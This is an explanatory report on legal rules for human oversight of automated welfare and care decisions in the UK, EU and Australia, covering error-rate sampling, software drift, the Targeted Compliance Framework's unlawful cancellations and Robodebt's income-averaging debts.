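The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D have allowed organisations to automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on the use of health and other sensitive data. *Humans in the lead* (LOTI and Shoosmiths, 2026) explains that UK data protection law has no concept of AI as such, so these articles also cover simple rule-based software.

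Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B limits the use of sensitive data. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on matters such as what counts as meaningful involvement.

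These safeguards apply only when a person was not meaningfully involved. If a points table sets Mrs Doyle's hours automatically, her authority must let her explain that her husband cannot help. If a conscientious caseworker reviews the same award using only the form, Article 22C no longer applies, although she needs to be heard just as much. She would have to rely on other rights, such as an ordinary appeal. An organisation can therefore reduce its legal duties by adding a reviewer, without learning anything more about the people affected by its decisions.

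The UK Information Commissioner's Office has found that employers misjudge whether humans are meaningfully involved in their recruitment decisions. In *Meaningful human involvement*, it reports that most of the employers it spoke to thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions. Managers could see each candidate's score and made the final choice themselves. In practice, many managers concentrated on the highest scores and were unlikely to read the answers of low-scoring candidates.

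The ICO illustrates this with a manager who receives candidates marked red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to check all of them but reads the green ones carefully and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Whether a decision counts as solely automated can therefore vary from one candidate to the next, even when the manager and the tool are the same.

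This case-by-case approach fits the way people work better than a single label for the whole process, but it is hard to enforce because a rejected candidate cannot see whether the manager spent ten seconds or ten minutes on an application. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes the wider UK law on AI as "patchy and confused" and notes that no single body co-ordinates it.

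### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, a term the Act uses explicitly.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant to the system's purpose.

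These duties address reviewers' working conditions more directly than Article 22 does, and they apply however involved the reviewer is. But "support" is a vague term, and the Act sets no minimum review time per case. The Act also cannot ensure that awareness of automation bias prevents it, given evidence that training reduces the bias without eliminating it. The postponement covers both articles, so they will not apply to the listed uses until December 2027.

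### The duty to inquire

In English administrative law, courts ask instead whether a public authority knew enough to decide. The leading case, *Tameside*, arose in 1976 when a newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools. To do so, it had to choose pupils within a few months, while teachers were threatening not to co-operate. The education secretary considered the council's plan unreasonable and ordered it to go ahead with the comprehensive schools that the previous council had agreed to.

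The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had addressed the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection process without them.

Mrs Doyle's authority made a similar mistake. It knew that another adult lived in the house but had not found out whether he could help. But a court might not intervene, because later cases leave the choice of inquiries mainly to the authority. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. It is not enough that a phone call would have been sensible. The Court of Appeal has added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more it needs the relevant information.

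Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority's duty to inquire should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. The extent of the inquiry would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system. This would help fill the gap left by Article 22C, because the duty applies to decisions that a person makes with automated advice.

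In 2020 the English Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

Huq disagrees with Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, about how strict the courts should be. Craig doubts that the existing test is enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review where fundamental rights or other important interests are threatened. Huq thinks the existing test can adapt. If an official relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become so important that deciding without it is irrational.

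Suppose an authority relied on a supplier's accuracy figures from another region and ran no tests of its own. Under Huq's approach, a court would ask whether any reasonable authority could have been satisfied with those figures. It might well decide that one could, if the regions were similar and the stakes were modest. A court following Craig could examine the quality of the evidence more closely and find it inadequate, even though some reasonable authorities would have accepted it.

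Craig's approach would probably catch weak evidence more often, and the Epic sepsis model shows how misleading a supplier's figures can be in a new setting. But judges would have to evaluate statistical tests, which few are trained to do, and authorities might spend more on producing defensible paperwork than on improving the system. Huq's version would be a smaller change for the courts, but its effect depends on judges recognising when an official has relied heavily on the software.

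### The rule against fettering discretion

An official who knows enough can still act unlawfully by fettering their legal discretion, although they may adopt firm policies. In *British Oxygen* (1970), the Board of Trade had discretion to give grants for new equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each and received no grant for them. The House of Lords allowed the policy because the board had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

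By the same reasoning, an official may usually follow a model's recommendation, but the authority must not configure the software so that the official cannot depart from it. If the statute prescribes the result, there is no discretion to fetter. Australia's department makes this kind of argument about its aged-care rules.

An official can also give away a decision by always following someone else. In *Lavender* (1970), a housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on good farmland because the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal, since the housing minister's policy had in effect handed the decision to a colleague who had no legal power to make it. An official who always accepts a model's recommendation is in a similar position, although a court might regard software as the official's own tool rather than another decision-maker.

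Both cases show the limits of judicial review as a safeguard. Sales considers its methods only partly suited to scrutinising automated decisions, and a court can use them only after someone brings a claim. The rule against fettering protects an applicant who has something new to tell the authority, but it helps Mrs Doyle less if she doesn't know that her husband's condition matters.

### An official who approves 200 recommendations a day

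Suppose an official works seven hours a day and approves 200 recommendations from a statistical model that sets home-care hours. That leaves 420 / 200 = 2.1 minutes for each person. The official has the authority to change any award but never does. The rules above treat this arrangement differently:

| Rule | What matters | Effect of approving 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act risk class | The provider's intended purpose | None, because a model that recommends care awards is high-risk at any caseload |
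| AI Act, Article 26 | The official's competence, training, authority and support | Suggests too little support if the files need more time |
| GDPR Article 22 and UK Article 22A | Whether the official really considers each award | Suggests token review, unless most files are simple |
| *Tameside* duty | Whether the authority took reasonable steps to learn what it needed | May be lawful if the files contain the necessary facts and, on Huq's view, the authority has checked the model |
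| Rule against fettering | Willingness to depart from the recommendation | Lawful if the official would listen to a good reason, unlawful if the policy is always to approve |

A regulator could not answer any of these questions from the average of 2.1 minutes alone and would need to see how the official divides the time. If 180 files are routine renewals that take one minute each, the official has 12 minutes for each of the other 20.

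The lack of changes also does not prove by itself that the review was token. The official approves 4,000 recommendations over 20 working days. If 1 percent are wrong, 40 wrong awards have gone through. The official may have only skimmed the files. But if the errors all came from facts missing from the files, an official who read every page could also have approved all 4,000. A regulator could distinguish the two cases by checking whether the files for some of the wrong awards contained enough information to reveal the mistake.

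The answer may also differ between groups of applicants. Suppose 40 of the day's 200 recommendations are refusals, and the official spends seven minutes on each. That takes 280 minutes and leaves 140 for the other 160 files, or about 52 seconds each. Under the ICO's approach, the official probably makes a meaningful decision on the refusals but not on the awards, which would include Mrs Doyle's four hours.

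## How to check outcomes across many decisions

An official who approves 200 awards a day might learn from a phone call that one of them is wrong, but not whether the same mistake affects ten households or a thousand. Some faults also can't be seen in any single file. Suppose software gives each of 50,000 households half an hour of care a week less than it needs, a total shortfall of 25,000 hours a week. A conscientious reviewer would probably accept every one of these awards, because two nurses' assessments could easily differ by half an hour.

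Auditors can use outcome monitoring to estimate how common an error is and find out how people fared after a decision, even when nobody can read the software that made it. Caetano and colleagues point out that auditors are used to asking staff why they made a decision, and may find it hard to question a system that keeps no record of its reasons. An auditor who visits a sample of households can find out how many have too little care without knowing how the software set their hours, though fixing the problem would require that knowledge.

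### From a purpose to a verdict on each case

"Giving people the care they need" is too vague to check. Mrs Doyle's authority could say instead that, six months after an award, the person should be washed, dressed and fed every day, and no relative should be giving care that they cannot safely give. A visitor can answer yes or no to each part. The statement omits the points total because that is the system's own target.

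Australia's Age Pension, which goes to 2.67 million people, lacks a check of this kind. The Department of Social Services told a Senate inquiry in 2023 that the pension aims to give people an acceptable standard of living. But according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the Age Pension* (2026), the department measures the share of older people who receive the pension or other income support, and aims to keep it at or below 75 percent. This shows how many people get money, but not whether they can live on it. The department replied that poverty and self-reliance have many causes outside its control. Although that is true, a government review in 2020 was still able to compare retirees' living standards with those of the community. It found that most retirees reached a minimum standard of living and that many private renters needed more help.

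The authority should track several outcomes, because any one of them can mislead. Hospital admissions are easy to count, but many have nothing to do with home care. Strain on a relative matters a great deal in a household like the Doyles', but someone has to ask about it.

Next, the authority draws a random sample from all its decisions, including refusals and awards that nobody questioned. Without the refusals, it would have selective labels, meaning outcomes only for the people it approved. In *Accuracy and Timeliness of Welfare Payments* (2023), the Australian National Audit Office recommended checking whether sampled disability pensioners still qualified on medical grounds. The department refused because this would put an extra burden on people chosen by chance. The objection is reasonable, but leaving out medical changes had inflated the reported accuracy.

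Qualified people then decide each sampled case again with fuller information. A nurse might visit the home, talk to the family, read the medical records and decide the hours of care before seeing the software's award. The nurse should also establish what the person needed on the date of the award, because someone who has had a stroke since then may need more care now even if the original award was right.

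### How many cases to check

If nurses redecide 300 random cases and find no errors, the authority can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 percent. If the rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. More generally, when a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence.

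One percent of 50,000 decisions is 500 households. The one percent limit also covers only errors the nurses can recognise. If they recognise 70 percent of errors, the limit for all errors rises to about 1.4 percent. If they read only the form, they could find no errors and still learn almost nothing about errors like Mrs Doyle's.

It takes a larger sample to estimate an error rate precisely. For an expected rate p and a margin of error d, the number of cases needed for 95 percent confidence is

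n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate an error rate of 2 percent to within half a percentage point, the authority needs about 3,000 cases (1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005²). With 300 cases, the margin would be about 1.6 points, which is enough to rule out a very high error rate but not to tell 2 percent from 3 percent.

Very small samples are almost useless for estimating error rates. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs runs the Age Pension for about 3,800 veterans and their partners. In the six months to April 2022, it completed 178 claims and checked two of them. Both were correct, so it recorded a score of 100 percent against a target of 95. Even if it had picked the two at random, the result would be compatible with an error rate as high as 78 percent. In the next six months, it checked 13 claims and found eight wrong.

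The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If couples over 80 make up 5 percent of home-care decisions, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Finding no errors among 15 couples shows only that their error rate is probably below 18 percent, so the authority should sample more of them. Suppose it checks 300 of these couples and 300 other applicants, and finds 36 errors among the couples (12 percent) and 6 among the others (2 percent). The difference is 10 percentage points, plus or minus about 4. To get the overall error rate, the authority has to weight each group by its share of decisions, which gives 0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.5 percent. Dividing 42 errors by 600 cases would overstate the rate at 7 percent.

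### Deciding in advance when to act

Managers who see the results before deciding what counts as a bad result may be tempted to accept whatever they find. They also need a reason for where they set the limit between acceptable and bad results. In a 2023 audit, the Australian National Audit Office found that the Department of Social Services had no established rationale for its target of 95 percent accuracy in welfare payments.

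Suppose Mrs Doyle's authority accepts an error rate of 2 percent and checks 300 random cases a month. It expects about six errors and investigates if it finds 12 or more. If the true rate stays at 2 percent, it will have a false alarm about once every four or five years. If the rate doubles to 4 percent, the chance of an alert is slightly over half in the first month and about 90 percent within three months. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

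The authority also has to decide how it will respond to each result. It might look for the cause after 12 errors, and after 20 it might have caseworkers check every award of the affected type before the letter goes out. One person left in danger could be enough to suspend the system for similar cases, if the cause is likely to affect others. Suspension requires another way to make decisions, which Arkansas lacked when a judge barred its algorithm. Before restoring the system, the authority should run the repaired version on the cases that went wrong and then check a new random sample, because a repair can cause errors elsewhere.

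### What routine figures leave out

Most organisations already collect figures on accuracy, overrides, complaints and appeals. Collecting these costs less than making home visits, but each figure can look good even when many decisions are wrong.

Accuracy rates depend on what counts as an error. Services Australia, which pays the country's benefits, reported that it paid people accurately 98.9 percent of the time, according to YourLifeChoices' *Audit office calls out accuracy and timeliness of Centrelink payments*. The auditors estimated that only 81.4 percent of recipients were getting the correct payment in 2021–22. The agency's measure left out recipients' own mistakes, such as failing to report a change in income. That measure may help a manager track staff errors, but it misses pensioners who receive the wrong amount because they misunderstood a form.

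An override rate does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 awards are wrong and caseworkers change 50 awards, an override rate of 5 percent. No wrong awards remain if they correct the 50 wrong ones, but 100 awards are wrong if they change 50 that were right. The authority needs to know how often caseworkers change wrong awards and how often they change right ones, and it can learn this only by redeciding a sample of both changed and unchanged cases.

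Complaints can draw attention to one problem and leave another unnoticed. Age Pension complaints rose by 80 percent between 2021–22 and 2023–24, from 14,108 to 25,362, although the number of recipients grew by only 2 percent. Nearly two-thirds of the increase came from people who said they had waited too long for a claim to progress. The complaints were good evidence of delays, which had grown. But the estimated accuracy of payments hardly changed, so the complaints would have misled a manager who used them to judge accuracy.

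Counting successful appeals understates the error rate because it misses wrong decisions that nobody appeals. Suppose 2,500 of 50,000 decisions are wrong and 8 percent of the people affected by those errors appeal. Even if every appeal succeeds, the authority finds only 200 errors and would put its error rate at 0.4 percent instead of 5 percent. If it made the appeal form harder to find and half as many people appealed, the apparent error rate would fall to 0.2 percent.

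The Age Pension figures suggest a similar gap. Services Australia received about 8,600 requests a year to review its decisions. Its sample checks suggest that about 13 percent of recipients, or roughly 330,000 people, were underpaid at any one time. Even if every request had come from an underpaid recipient, fewer than 3 percent of those underpaid would have asked for a review.

### How auditors estimated the Age Pension errors

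The Australian National Audit Office reported that between July 2021 and June 2024 Services Australia underpaid Age Pension recipients by an estimated A$1.33 billion and overpaid them by A$3.67 billion. The auditors used the agency's Payment Accuracy Review Program instead of reassessing pensioners themselves. They had judged the program largely robust in 2023, although they could reproduce only a third of the results it had reported for welfare payments.

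Under this programme, staff review the income, assets and relationship status of a sample of recipients and work out what each should have received in a particular fortnight. The samples for the three years included 10,764 people. For each year, the agency adds the overpayments and underpayments, weighted to represent all recipients, and divides the total by the sum paid to the sample. It then applies that percentage to the year's spending. Over the three years, the error was 3.03 percent of A$165 billion, or about A$5 billion.

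Adding the yearly margins of error gives a range of A$4.31 billion to A$5.68 billion. This range is wider than necessary because the sampling errors are unlikely to be in the same direction every year. If they are independent from year to year, the range is roughly A$4.6 billion to A$5.4 billion.

The agency aimed to pay 97 percent of the money accurately, and its estimates for the last two years were 96.95 and 96.97 percent. The auditors recorded both as misses, but each estimate had a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points either way, so the samples were too imprecise to tell whether the agency had met its target.

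The error rate is much higher when measured by people than by dollars. About 17 percent of sampled recipients got too much and 13 percent too little, so 30 percent received the wrong amount even though about 97 percent of the money was right. The rates differ because most errors were small compared with the pension. The agency added overpayments and underpayments together. If it had subtracted the underpayments instead, the total would have been A$2.34 billion, and the money owed to underpaid pensioners would have made the agency's performance look better.

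Checks that did not use random samples gave different results, which do not measure how common errors are among all recipients. In the agency's compliance programme, 44 percent of Age Pension reviews led to a reduction, and nearly all the savings came from matching records of deaths. Staff also began asking people on various benefits whether their circumstances had changed. Of the resulting updates, 21 percent raised the payment and 9 percent lowered it. This suggests that asking people can uncover underpayments that a search for overpayments would miss.

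Even the random samples missed a fault that probably began with a software release in June 2010. When some people moved to the Age Pension from another benefit, the software left their retirement savings out of the means test. Services Australia fixed this in December 2022 and waived 26,409 overpayments worth A$19.8 million. If its samples had always been about as large as in recent years and each overpayment had lasted a year, the samples would have included about 37 of these cases, so they are unlikely to have missed the fault by chance. The reviewers may have seen some of the cases and trusted the software's calculations. An internal review found that the agency trained staff to trust them and did not independently check calculations on a large scale.

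### Drift in cases, behaviour and law

A sample's results apply to the period it came from and can go out of date through drift. Drift in cases is a change in who applies or in what they report. If a retirement village opens nearby, for example, the share of applicants over 85 may double. Statistical tests can detect such changes without any information about outcomes, by comparing recent forms with those from when the authority tested the system. A chi-squared test compares the share of applicants giving each answer, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of a quantity such as age.

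These tests can be too sensitive to be useful on their own. With 50,000 forms in each period, a rise in the share of couples from 40 to 41 percent would be statistically significant but would probably do no harm. When a test shows that the forms have changed, someone still has to find out whether the awards have become worse.

Drift in behaviour changes what the same answers mean. Suppose a local factory reopens and many daughters who used to cook lunch for their parents go back to work. The form covers only adults in the house, so the answers stay the same while the need for care rises. No test of the forms could detect this, but a new round of home visits could. Applicants may also learn which answers earn points. A test might then detect the change in answers, but it would not show whether people had become frailer or had learned how to fill in the form.

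*Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on EU data protection and AI law, gives the example of a university that starts teaching many courses in Chinese. Its software for predicting students' results takes no account of language skills. A student who is good at mathematics might now struggle because they cannot follow the lectures, but the students' records could look the same as before.

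A change in the law can make automated awards wrong overnight. If a new rule raises the minimum award from 1 April and nobody updates the software, the forms and awards will look just like those from March, so statistical monitoring would find nothing unusual. Someone has to follow changes in the law, work out the correct awards for a set of test cases and run the software on them before the new rule takes effect.

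### What current rules require

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring the model as clients and markets change. If errors keep exceeding a bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance is not enforceable. It also defines model risk as potential adverse financial consequences, so a bank could follow it closely without checking how a wrong refusal affected an applicant. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the regulators, withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and announced plans to seek information on banks' use of AI.

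Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation using a high-risk system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and tell the provider about serious incidents. The provider must then inform the authorities and fix the system. An organisation could report every serious incident and still not know the system's error rate. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* recommends broader monitoring that draws on the system's logs and on conversations with the staff who operate it and the people it may affect.

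The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has the most specific advice on when to act. It suggests measures of whether a system is fit for purpose, limits on acceptable performance, and alerts when results differ from pre-launch tests. It also recommends procedures for bypassing or switching off the system, with a backup in place.

| | US bank guidance | EU AI Act | UK toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
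| Status | Not enforceable | Binding, from December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses | Guidance for government teams |
| Software covered | Statistical models and AI, except generative and agentic AI | High-risk AI systems | AI products |
| Main check | Outputs against real outcomes | Operation according to the provider's instructions | Performance against set limits and earlier tests |
| Response to a problem | Adjust, recalibrate or rebuild | Tell the provider, which must fix it | Investigate, bypass or switch off |

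The UK toolkit's scoring of complaints is less helpful. It rates an increase of less than 1 percent as negligible and one of more than 8 percent as catastrophic. A rise from 50 to 55 complaints at a small service would therefore be rated catastrophic, while 2,300 errors that nobody complained about would not affect the score. The toolkit also suggests measuring the percentage of interactions that result in errors, which would be a better guide if the organisation used random samples to find the errors.

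None of the three sets a sample size or requires qualified people to decide a random set of cases again with fuller information. They also focus on statistical models and AI. The US guidance expressly excludes simple rule-based software, and the AI Act probably does not cover such software either. But the Age Pension software applies rules that people wrote, and its fault lasted about twelve years.

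### When experts disagree or the outcome comes years later

Redeciding cases is hardest when qualified people disagree about the right answer. They disagree even when applying a means test. Age Pension review officers changed more decisions than they upheld, and in over half of the changed cases they relied on the same facts or evidence as the original officer. Some of these changes corrected plain mistakes, but others reflected a different view of the evidence or a different use of discretion.

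The authority can have two nurses assess each sampled household independently. Suppose that in 300 cases both nurses consider 12 awards wrong, only one considers another 24 wrong, and both accept the rest. The authority should report that the nurses agreed that 4 percent of awards were wrong and disagreed about a further 8 percent. A single error rate would not show how much the result depends on which nurse does the assessment. The nurses can discuss the disputed cases to find out whether they noticed different facts or disagree about what the service is for, such as whether a frail husband should be expected to cook. A second visit may settle a dispute about facts, but the elected council should decide what the service is for.

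Disagreement can still reveal a bias in the software. If the software's awards varied like a third nurse's, they would be the lowest of the three in about 100 of 300 cases. If they were the lowest in 200, the software would be systematically awarding less than the nurses, even if the nurses often disagreed with each other. The authority would then have to decide whether it had intended this.

Some outcomes take years to appear, which makes their causes hard to separate. Better home care might keep people out of nursing homes, but so might a healthier diet or a helpful neighbour. The Australian department raised the same difficulty about measuring poverty. A threshold in the rules can help. Under Mrs Doyle's points table, a person with 5 points gets four hours a week and a person with 6 gets ten, although their needs are nearly the same. Suppose 18 percent of 1,000 people with 5 points move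 into a nursing home within two years, compared with 12 percent of 1,000 people with 6 points. The difference is 6 percentage points, plus or minus about 3. Diets and neighbours should be similar in both groups, so the extra care is the most likely explanation. The comparison would fail if assessors had raised the people they worried about most to 6 points.

For outcomes that take longer to appear, the authority can use early signs, such as missed meals six weeks after an award, and check in older cases whether they predicted what happened later. The link between early signs and later outcomes can change over time, so the authority has to keep following some households for years and record which version of the software made each award. New Age Pension recipients stay on the payment for an estimated 17 years on average, and few systems will remain unchanged for that long. In the meantime,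 the authority could limit the software to decisions that staff can later reverse. For example, staff can raise an award of four hours after a visit, but a person who has sold their house to pay for a nursing home cannot easily go back.

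## How organisations lose understanding and control of their systems

A home visit can show that Mrs Doyle's award is wrong. To prevent the same error for other households, someone at the authority must know which rule caused it and have the power to change that rule. Organisations lose both through ordinary events, such as when Parliament amends an act, an analyst retires or a contract leaves the code with a supplier. Better documentation can help an organisation that no longer understands its software, but it does little when the organisation's lawyers understand the fault and can't get anyone to act.

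### A law that changed and software that did not

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job applications. It applies to about 640,000 people a month. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy and runs the software. Contracted companies, known as providers, set most people's tasks and report failures, and Services Australia decides on the heaviest penalties. A person who collects five demerits in six months can enter a "penalty zone", where a first failure costs one week's benefit and a second costs two. After a third, the person loses the payment altogether, waits four weeks and has to apply again.

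Until April 2022, the law said that an official "must" impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials who found no reasonable excuse also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was the right response. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

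In practice, officials still considered only whether the person had an excuse. As soon as an official recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), this continued until July 2024, affected 964 people and was unlawful. Some of them might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances.

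A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), describes the people affected. First Nations people made up 46 percent of them, compared with about 16 percent of people using the providers' services. Almost a quarter had a recorded difficulty such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy, which an official with discretion could have taken into account. By December 2025, 604 people had received an average of about A$1,445 each, roughly the four weeks' benefit they had lost. The Ombudsman considered the compensation scheme unfair, partly because people who had lost more had to find old records to prove it.

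### Why nobody noticed

The department had intended the amendment to reflect what officials already did, so it planned no changes to the software. Its policy team assumed the legal team knew the cancellations were automatic. The legal team assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant, and later said it had never designed the amendment to support automation.

Services Australia came close to finding the problem. In April 2021, a month before the government introduced the bill, the agency's staff asked what removing "must" would mean and called a meeting on the bill "critically important". After the meeting, the department wrote that the bill was not meant to change any processes and that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had reached that view.

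Later checks could not find the fault because they relied on the same assumption. The department tested its software against its own business rules, the written instructions that programmers turn into code, and those rules hadn't changed either. Services Australia's quality checkers looked for individual decisions that the law did not support, but they assumed the automatic step was lawful. A fresh review of random cases would also have missed the problem if the reviewers had worked from the staff manual instead of the act.

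An early sign of this kind of failure is an amended law with no matching change to the code, the manual or staff training. A small set of test cases, written from the new law by someone outside the software team, could then show whether the change matters. Here, the testers could have used the government's own example of a person who missed a morning appointment without an excuse but attended that afternoon. That test would have shown that the software cancelled the payment without prompting an official for a decision.

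### Slow to stop

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. By waiting, it left job seekers to bear the risk that the advice was right. If cancellations had run at a steady rate, over a third would have come after the lawyers' first warning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether the department should have stopped in September, but thought it had enough information to act by March.

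The department also found it hard to stop the software after deciding to. In September 2024 it paused another type of cancellation, for people who did not get back in touch with their provider within four weeks, but the software then cancelled 45 more payments. The department had hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the system. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) attributes the further cancellations to weak controls over automated processing. It recommends a block that would keep cancellations from reaching Services Australia's computers whenever the department has paused them.

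An organisation can test whether it has this kind of control by rehearsing a stop. Staff would pause one type of decision on a test copy of the system, feed in cases that would normally trigger it, and check that no letters or payment changes result. They would also need a safe way to deal with people whose cases are waiting.

### Code without recorded reasons

The software's designers gave it a rules engine, which keeps decision rules separate from the rest of the program so that staff can read and change them. Over the years, programmers bypassed it by writing fixes directly into the code. Deloitte found thousands of lines that were duplicated, contradictory or needlessly complicated. No full register linked each piece of code to a rule and each rule to the law. The system also had no dedicated maintenance budget, although Deloitte did not think that fully explained its condition.

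Without a record of why code was written, a programmer cannot tell whether an odd-looking line of code is a mistake or protects someone. In April 2020, the department's IT staff found an error that kept people in the penalty zone too long. Programme staff did not discover until July 2023 that this error and a related one had led to wrong penalties. The two errors affected 1,165 people, and the repair introduced another error that wrongly penalised 73.

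Some faults had been there since the start. Deloitte found that in two of the three incidents it examined, the code did exactly what its designers had specified in 2018. The specification had misstated the policy, so testing the code against it would not have revealed the faults.

When staff answer "why does it do that?" by describing what the code does, the organisation may have lost track of the reasons for its rules. Recovering those reasons is slow, because someone has to reconstruct them from old emails, legal advice and people's memories. For new rules, it takes much less work to record the legal source, the reason, the person who approved the choice and a test case when programmers write the code. In Mrs Doyle's case, the entry for the three-point deduction might read "assumes the other adult can help". A caseworker who saw that would know that the deduction should not apply when the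 other adult cannot help.

Deloitte's findings warrant some caution. It had only a limited view of the older code and no access to live data. It also had to replace the first version of its report because of faulty references, after using a language model to help prepare it. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The corrected version kept the same findings. The department accepted the main finding, that the software did not follow the law, and the Ombudsman's separate investigation found the same.

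### Responsibility without an owner

Nobody was responsible for the whole framework. The department owned the policy, Services Australia made the penalty decisions and the providers knew the job seekers. There could be a gap between them even if each did its own part correctly.

Information about people's circumstances also went unrecorded. Before people enter the penalty zone, Services Australia assesses whether they can do the tasks their provider has set. It found that 51 percent of the 3,820 people with providers it assessed between July and September 2024 could not. The main reason for this finding was newly disclosed information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman points out that some people may already have told their provider, who had not recorded it. Others did not know that it mattered.

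The assessments probably saved many people from penalties, so the high figure partly shows a safeguard working. It also suggests that the earlier decisions were poor and that the corrections were not reaching the people who made them. An organisation can look for this kind of gap by asking each unit who would fix a particular fault. If the policy and IT teams name each other, nobody is taking responsibility for fixing it.

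The usual remedy is to give one person authority over the law, the software and daily operations. The department and Services Australia have now agreed a protocol on who does what when the law changes. A single owner can become attached to a mistaken view, so the other agency still needs to be able to object and get a written answer. Services Australia asked the right question in 2021 but accepted the department's assurance too easily.

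### The framework in 2026

The power at the centre of the case was still on hold in late 2026. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, published in August, the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, said he expected the power to return in the first quarter of 2027. The government had promised money for safeguards in December 2025, in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*. It has also committed to involving people in key decisions.

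More human involvement will not be enough by itself, because an official already took part in each of the unlawful cancellations. The officials needed to know that there was a second question, and the software needed a way to record "no excuse, but do not cancel".

On 26 October 2026 the department resumed cancelling payments for people who do not reconnect with their provider within four weeks and suspending payments for people who refuse suitable work. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the returning rules in one year before the pause. These cancellations were therefore far more common than those the Ombudsman investigated. Welfare groups wanted the government to drop the plan because they thought problems with the law and safeguards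 remained unresolved, according to *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (The Point, 2026).

Parliament's safeguard is also late. The 2022 act required the secretary of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as fairness, privacy and freedom from bias. The department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October. It had earlier delayed the work so that the rules would match the government's response to the failed Robodebt system.

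### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt began in 2015 as a way to recover overpaid benefits. Welfare officials had long compared the earnings people reported with what employers told the tax office. They treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and could ask the employer for payslips. Under the new scheme, people had to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes for work from years earlier. If they did not reply or could not supply the details, the software spread their annual income evenly across the fortnights they had worked for an employer, or across the whole year.

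Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100 in that fortnight. A shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000 over 13 fortnights, and claims no benefit. The shop then closes, and the worker correctly receives $550 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, so the worker owes nothing.

The software averages the $26,000 over the year, which gives $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. At that income, the benefit would have been 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $100. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit and sends the worker a bill for $5,850.

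Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone on the same benefit all year who failed to report a single fortnight's pay of $2,600 would average $100 a fortnight. The software would find no debt, although the person owes $550 because they should have received nothing in the fortnight they worked. The law based the benefit on earnings in each fortnight, which cannot be worked out from an annual total.

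### How warnings failed to stop it

In late 2014, before the Robodebt scheme started, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that using averages to raise debts was inconsistent with the law. But the proposal that went to ministers in early 2015 stated that no new legislation was needed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, traced how the proposal came to omit the lawyers' warning.

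By late 2016 the scheme was sending about 20,000 letters a week, and people began to challenge their debts. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. He and other members ruled the same way in further cases. The government did not appeal these decisions; an appeal would have risked a public ruling from a higher authority. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and each one bound the agency only in that person's case, so the agency could cancel one debt and go on raising thousands of others in the same way.

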